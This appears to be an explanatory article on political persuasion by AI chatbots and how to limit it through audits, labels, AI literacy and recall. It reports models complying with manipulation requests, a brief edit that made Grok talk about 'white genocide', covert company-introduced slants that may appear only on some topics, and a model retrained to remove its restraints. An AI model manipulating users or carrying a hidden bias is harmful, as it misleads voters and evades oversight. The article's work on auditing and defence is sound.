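A company's risk framework is evidently a poor guide to how its models behave. OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion, yet its model resisted most. Gemini 3 Pro usually complied, although Google DeepMind had a threshold for manipulation. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) also covers harmful manipulation, but the earlier Grok 4 was among the most compliant models. This is partly because testing how well a model can persuade differs from testing what it will refuse to do. King notes that Google DeepMind tests its safeguards separately.

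Truthfulness helps most against claims that are mostly false, as these conspiracy theories were. On a tax or a referendum, both sides have many true arguments, so a chatbot that makes only true claims could still push millions of voters in one direction. A determined group could also retrain a model to remove its restraints, as the researchers did with GPT-4o for their first experiment.

### AI literacy and labels

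Teaching people about AI might make them harder to mislead. Across their four experiments, Costello and colleagues found that people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade, while frequent users of AI and more educated people were harder to persuade. These differences between people don't show that teaching someone about AI would make them harder to persuade.

Teaching people only to distrust chatbots could backfire. People with more trust in AI were easier to move in both directions, so reducing that trust might also weaken accurate corrections. It would be better to teach people to distinguish good claims from bad ones, but that is difficult during a conversation. The AI made about 35 claims per conversation, and few people would stop to check them all.

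Warning labels failed to neutralise tailored adverts or slanted writing assistants in earlier experiments, and recognising a chatbot's political bias did not protect people from its influence.

Labels that record where content came from could do more against synthetic consensus. OpenAI helps steer C2PA, an industry group that develops standards for such records, and has supported state laws on the subject. However, a label showing that AI wrote a post doesn't identify who controls the account, so readers still can't tell whether ten labeled posts came from ten people or one.

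### The case for outside audits

Outside audits are most useful when the company may have biased its own model. Users see only their own conversations, and a company that introduced a bias on purpose has little reason to report it.

Auditors can also detect a slant in a chatbot's answers far more easily than measure the slant's effect on people. Suppose a chatbot supports one side in 52.5% of its answers and the other in 47.5% when asked matching questions. An auditor would need about 3,100 independent answers to have an 80% chance of detecting this 5-point gap. A computer could collect those answers in a day, whereas measuring a small change in human opinion takes thousands of volunteers.

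The Code requires companies to give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the most capable version of a model on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Companies may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally cannot delay publication of the evaluators' findings for more than 30 business days. They must also give the EU's AI Office the model's system prompt. Some of these duties don't apply to models similar to ones already considered safe.

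These rules might not catch a sudden change like the one that made Grok talk about "white genocide". That edit lasted about a day, whereas OpenAI, for example, decides every six months whether to update its reports on its most capable models. To catch such changes, auditors would need to question the live product continually, including through ordinary accounts that the company can't identify as theirs. They would also have to cover many subjects, because a covert slant may appear only on certain topics. Even if they found bias, they would not learn from these tests how many people it had influenced.

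### Limiting reach and undoing change

A truthful or reluctant model is less persuasive in each conversation, while other safeguards limit how many people it reaches. Platforms can delete networks of fake accounts, and AI companies can ban customers who run influence campaigns. Samwald and colleagues also suggest releasing a model to a small group first and widening access gradually. These measures work against outsiders but do little if the company uses its own chatbot to persuade its users.

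The Code also allows for withdrawing or recalling a model. The experiment with X's algorithm suggests that doing so may not restore people's earlier opinions, so the company may also have to correct what the model told them.

Audits make it easier to correct a chatbot's influence if they find the problem early. Suppose a slanted chatbot reaches 100,000 new people a day. If auditors discover the slant after three days, 300,000 people need a correction, compared with 6 million after 60 days.

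The company then has to know who heard the false claims. If it has kept its users' conversations, it can send each affected person a correction of the particular claims they heard. But keeping the conversations puts users' privacy at risk, especially if they discussed politics or health. If the company has deleted the conversations, it can still send a correction to all its users, but this would introduce the false claims to many people who had never heard them.
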